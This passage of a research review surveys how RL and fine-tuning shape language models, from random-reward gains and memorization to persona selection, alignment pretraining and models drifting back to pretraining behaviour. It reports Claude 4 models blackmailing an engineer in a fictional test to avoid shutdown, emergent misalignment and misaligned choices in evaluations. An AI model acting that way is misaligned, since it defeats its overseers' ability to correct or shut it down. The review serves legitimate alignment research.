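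Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to more than 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed fixed, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a rise to 100% about 11.5. The increase in code can therefore explain at most around half of the gain from coin-toss rewards, unless training also raised the two accuracies.

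In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues point to clipping as the reason random rewards favour a model's existing habits. Clipping is a limit in GRPO that stops an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it past 1, so clipping restrains only its decreases. It restrains both increases and decreases for a token with a probability of 0.01. Random updates that would otherwise cancel out therefore push the model towards what it already does most.

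Others doubt that this is the main cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiments and attributes much of Qwen's apparent gain to adapting to the prompt template and memorizing the test. As evidence of memorization, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that when shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new test that no model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

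Neither writing code nor being a Qwen model can fully explain why faulty rewards help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they also helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although the model almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave the same answers and random rewards to OLMo 2 models from different stages of training, and the models changed by different amounts, so the effect depends on what the model has already learned.

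These experiments show that some RL gains come from eliciting abilities the model already had, but not that all of them do. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage over the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Researchers who test an RL method only on Qwen and MATH-500 can't tell whether the model learned anything from their reward.

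### Larger models learn faster

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, smaller models gained less from random rewards, perhaps because they had less to elicit. With proper rewards, larger models also seem to learn more from each problem. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* used more than 50,000 mathematics problems and fitted the results with

$$\log L = -k(N) \log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

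Here *D* is the amount of training data and *N* the number of parameters. *L* is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, so it isn't the loss in nats used for SFT. The exponent *k* (unrelated to the *k* in pass@k) rises with size towards a maximum. For Qwen2.5 base models, one fit puts the maximum at 0.135 and *N*₀ at 11.5 billion, which gives:

| Parameters | Data exponent | Errors removed by ten times the data |
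| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 0.006 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.051 | 11% |
| 32 billion | 0.099 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.116 | 24% |

In SFT, by contrast, O'Neill and colleagues found that extra data reduced loss by nearly the same percentage at three model sizes. RL may really differ, because a larger model gets the right answer more often, so fewer of its groups of attempts are all wrong and it learns from more of its practice. But the measure could also make larger models appear to have an advantage that gradually saturates, even if every model improved equally on each step of a problem. In the earlier example of eight-step problems, extra data removed a fifth of every model's errors per step. The weak model would get 3% fewer problems wrong, the middle one 10% fewer and the very good one 17% fewer, and the reduction would level off at 20% as errors became rare.

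Llama 3 models followed the same kind of curve with a lower maximum. The gains were mostly in mathematics. Scores on code and science barely changed, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. When compute was limited, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because it could take more training steps with the same amount of compute.

Larger models also did better under RL in two other comparisons. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a base model with a trillion parameters reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps of RL, while one with 104 billion reached 71.7% after 5,200. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models to complete long tasks with tools. When the only reward was for final success, a model with 1.5 billion parameters struggled to get started and one with 7 billion improved quickly, as one would expect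 if RL depends on early successes.

Larger models may improve faster under RL partly because they were pretrained on more data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varies both model size and the amount of pretraining data, and finds that the amount of data largely determines how fast RL improves a model. With the number of pretraining tokens held fixed, larger models improved only slightly faster.

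### What would count as a new ability

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states the usual criterion. If RL raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large *k* close to or below the base model's, it has shifted probability among solutions the model already had. If the model now solves problems that the base model couldn't solve in the same large number of attempts, RL has extended the boundary of what it can solve. That isn't sufficient to show a new ability, because a model can cross the boundary just by making familiar steps more reliable, as in the example with 18 operations.

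A stricter test would use a model whose pretraining data is fully known and check each step of a solution separately. This would show whether RL combines steps the base model can already do into solutions it never produced before, or teaches it a step it couldn't do. The closest existing experiment left one setting out of pretraining entirely, and RL failed there. That experiment covered only one tiny model and one kind of problem, but the evidence so far that RL combines existing steps is much stronger than the evidence that it teaches new ones.

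Knowing whether a model was trained with SFT or RL doesn't settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that both can reweight behaviour the model can already reach, and both might extend what it can reach.

Making a rare ability reliable counts as selection under the pass@k criterion. That seems right for a success rate of 1%, because anyone with a checker could have got the answer from the base model in a few hundred attempts. The label makes no sense at one in a trillion, because no one could ever have found the answer that way. Picking out an answer with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is about 7 for one in a hundred and 40 for one in a trillion. No natural point on that scale separates selection from creation, so reporting the success rate before and after training is more informative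 than arguing over the word. For a user who gets one attempt and has no way to check it, going from 1% to 90% is in practice a new ability.

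## Whether fine-tuning selects values and conduct learned in pretraining

One correct answer in 256 attempts can show that a model can solve a problem, but good conduct has to hold up in every conversation. The "alignment" in the superficial alignment hypothesis could mean a helpful assistant's manner or the values that govern what it does. LIMA's raters mostly judged manner, and LIMA was weakest on harmful requests. A thousand examples can teach a model to answer clearly and fully without determining how it will act when a user's goal conflicts with someone else's safety.

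If the hypothesis is also true of values, a base model can already write as an honest adviser, a flatterer or a scheming machine from a novel, and post-training makes one of these much more probable than the rest. Wherever the post-training examples don't determine how the model should act, its conduct would depend on its pretraining text. Developers would then have a reason to edit that text to shape conduct as well as knowledge.

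### Characters learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, sets out this idea in detail. It argues that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires some model of the people in it. In this account, post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

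The most striking evidence for the view that fine-tuning selects values and conduct learned in pretraining comes from training on a narrow task that changes a model's behavior elsewhere. After fine-tuning on archaic names for birds, a model stated that the United States has 38 states. Someone who used those names probably lived in the 19th century, when this was true, though the names themselves don't imply it. Training on one kind of bad conduct can also make a model behave badly in unrelated settings, an effect called emergent misalignment. In experiments with insecure code, the effect went away when the training prompts explicitly asked for such code, presumably because writing it on request is weak evidence of bad character.

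Statements about a character can also change a model's conduct without demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told the model to act as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Models' internal activity provides other evidence. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in it that separates the Assistant from other characters. The base models have the same direction, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts directions for character traits from a model early in its pretraining and finds that adding them to the post-trained model's activity still strengthens or weakens those traits.

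This is good evidence that post-training reuses what pretraining built, but it doesn't show which stage decides the model's values. A base model has to represent both honesty and dishonesty to predict ordinary text, and the fine-tuning data could still determine which of them the Assistant shows. *Value Drifts* (2025) supports that reading. It finds that SFT moves a model's stances towards those in the instruction data. The usual preference datasets then change these stances little, because the better and worse responses express similar values, but preference training on pairs with a deliberately wide gap in values can override them.

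Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Post-trained models have some internal features that their base models lack, though in one comparison these were under 1% of the total. Researchers may also find reused features easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin toss, in which heads would lead to a harmless probability problem and tails to a harmful task. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such prompts, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The researchers think their account could become less accurate as developers scale up post-training.

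### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

If a model learns the Assistant partly from what people write about AI, changing that writing should change its conduct. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Some models also trained on synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well, while others trained on documents in which the AI acts badly. Another model trained on text after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI.

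The test questions describe a situation, such as designing a successor system, and offer one aligned and one misaligned action. Each of the 2,671 questions in the main set had thousands of synthetic documents about similar scenarios. All models then went through the same SFT and preference training, adapted from Olmo 3's. Here is how often they chose the misaligned action, with a prompt after post-training that called the model helpful, honest and harmless:

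| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad-AI documents in the last 1% of training | 74% | 43% |
| Good-AI documents throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good-AI documents in the last 1% of training | 1% | 9% |

The good-AI documents helped far more than removing discussion of AI did. About two thirds of their advantage over ordinary text remained after post-training (25 points, down from 36). They also helped on 1,503 questions with no matching documents, where the base model's rate fell from 40% to 6%.

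Adding the documents only at the very end used roughly a tenth of the synthetic data and worked about as well after post-training. Developers could therefore apply the method to an existing base model. The result also weakens the case that values have to form early.

Models that were shown the bad-AI documents throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than models that were shown only ordinary text. This result doesn't fit a simple selection account, in which more bad examples in pretraining always mean a worse assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad conduct may be easier to train away from it.

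Some of the apparent misalignment in the 45% result for the model trained on ordinary text may reflect trouble with the question format. Each question had two options, and the researchers tested both orders, so a model that chose at random or always picked the first option would get 50%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias towards one position. The documents may have taught the other models what this kind of question is about.

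### How far the effect carries

Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from acting as an agent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a larger model, the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. It compares three versions of that model. One trained on 230,000 good-AI documents (about 340 million tokens), one on the same number of bad-AI documents, and one on neither. All three then had SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, but no safety training, which could have hidden the documents' effect.

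On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the original study. On seven tests of conduct in chat, the good-AI and bad-AI versions mostly scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the version without such documents. The bad-AI version scored better than the good-AI version on one test, which measures concern for people's long-term well-being. In tests where the model acts as an agent, the three versions' average scores didn't differ significantly.

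The documents had the most effect on questions that resembled them. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, regardless of how the stories end. But they tried only one collection of documents, and added it only after pretraining.

Anthropic got a more favourable result with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the relevant safety training had been ordinary chat without tools. They concluded that where this training had gaps, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

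Training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Gains from such documents also persisted through RL.

The two companies' results may conflict because their documents differed. Anthropic's describe a whole character and the reasons for its choices, while the ones OpenAI used describe choices in particular scenarios. This is a guess, because the models, the later training and most of the tests differed too. In tests by Tice and colleagues, two collections of stories about virtuous AIs both did much worse than the team's scenario documents, so fiction isn't reliably better.

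Kutasov and colleagues also found that the quality of fine-tuning examples can matter more than their number. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resists temptation, in scenarios much like the tests, cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the model's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens in which the model advises users who face ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. These results would make sense if a few revealing examples can identify a character that the model already represents, or if explaining a principle is simply a better way to teach it.

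Whether values need to be introduced from the start of pretraining is still an open question. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, to about 10% of pretraining documents. It compared adding the reflections throughout pretraining with adding the same ones only at the end. Models trained on them throughout followed the constitution better and made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike their training data. Their advantage on the dilemmas grew from about 4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens to 19 points at 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

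This result is the opposite of what Tice and colleagues found about timing. It also rests on only two data points, and model size and training data increased together, so one can't tell which mattered. Late insertion was as good or better at helping the model resist attempts to talk it into harmful answers. The benefits also shrank when the post-training responses didn't match the character from pretraining. Minder and colleagues therefore see post-training as necessary for attaching that character to the assistant.

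### When 164 examples outweigh 190 million tokens

Post-training examples often fit more than one set of values. In the LessWrong debate over LIMA, Nardo argued that such examples could have come from an honest writer or from a deceptive one who is behaving well for now. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) presents a harmless version of the problem. Its models assign crews to trading ships in an invented world, either by following a fair-minded charter or by choosing the cheapest crew.

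Researchers midtrained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and seeking profit lead to the same choice. In new cases where the two motives conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model midtrained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the same fine-tuning. In this experiment, the pretraining-style documents determined which motive the model followed, because the fine-tuning examples were consistent with both.

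Next they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher picks the cheapest crew, contrary to the charter. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse change cut the profit model's rate from 92% to 46%.

Treating fine-tuning as selection makes this less surprising. If *A* is the charter-following character and *B* the profit-seeking one, each example with prompt *x* and response *y* changes the odds between them:

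$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{examples})}{P(B \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}$$

Examples that are equally probable under both characters don't change the odds between them, however many there are. Suppose midtraining makes *A* a thousand times more probable than *B*, and each conflicting example is twice as probable under *B* as under *A*. Ten conflicting examples are then enough to cancel *A*'s advantage, since 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. The 164 examples were 2% of the data but contained all of its evidence about motive.

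Real training is messier than this, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only reweights characters. In conversation, the altered charter model still answered questions about the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking a model about its values is a poor test of what it will do.

Midtraining was also a weak substitute for fine-tuning examples of the rules. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the large model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described those two clauses without showing anyone following them. If fine-tuning had selected a character that follows the whole charter, the model should have followed all seven clauses.

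Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in a simple setting, and they expect that leading companies have better methods. All three of their main models, from 12 to 110 billion parameters, were sensitive to conflicting examples, so there is no sign that size alone removes this sensitivity.

### Drifting back

Cheap adaptation has a drawback: if a few examples are enough to select a way of behaving, a few others may be enough to select a different one. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make a stronger claim, that models tend to return to their pretraining distribution in particular. They call this *elasticity* and compare it to springs. In their theory, a little further training changes how well the model fits each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

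$$|D_{\text{pre}}| \, \Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{align}}| \, \Delta_{\text{align}}$$

Here |*D*| is the amount of data and Δ is the change in fit. If there was a million times more pretraining data than alignment data, the theory predicts that the fit to the alignment data changes a million times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. But the theory treats the model as a compressed record of all its data pooled together, so it ignores the order of training, and real models are trained on the alignment data last.

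Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points during SFT. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier copy on the later one's answers. This held in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets, though some differences were tiny. Moving back towards the base model therefore seems easier than moving away from it, unless the earlier copies' answers were just easier to predict.

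In another experiment, models trained on a larger number of positive film reviews wrote more positive text. After a little training on negative reviews, however, their positivity fell faster and ended up lower than that of models trained on fewer positive reviews. The drop was steep at first and then levelled off. A safety task showed the same pattern.

The effect grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, performance dropped faster at first and more slowly afterwards in the larger ones. The effect also grew with pretraining, in versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues plot these results without fitting a scaling law, so there is no exponent to compare with those for fine-tuning data.

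Both trends have other possible explanations. Larger models generally need fewer examples to reach a given loss, and that should apply to negative reviews as much as to positive ones. A larger model could therefore change faster because it learns faster, without any pull towards pretraining. TinyLlama has about a billion parameters, and at 3 trillion tokens it is in the range where Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes small models more fragile. Separating elasticity from fast learning would require training the models towards something equally new to them but no closer to the pretraining text.

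Either explanation is a problem for a developer who hopes to align a large model with a small dataset, because if a little data is enough to change the model once, a little more would be enough to change it again. But models don't seem to revert after just any further training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed about where post-training had left them. Post-training had changed some of those models only modestly, so there was little change to reverse. The examples also had almost nothing to do with conduct, so if fine-tuning selects a character learned in pretraining, they should not have affected which one was selected. Training on narrowly harmful advice, by contrast, made all four of their main models broadly misaligned, including the one trained on text about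 well-behaved AIs throughout pretraining.
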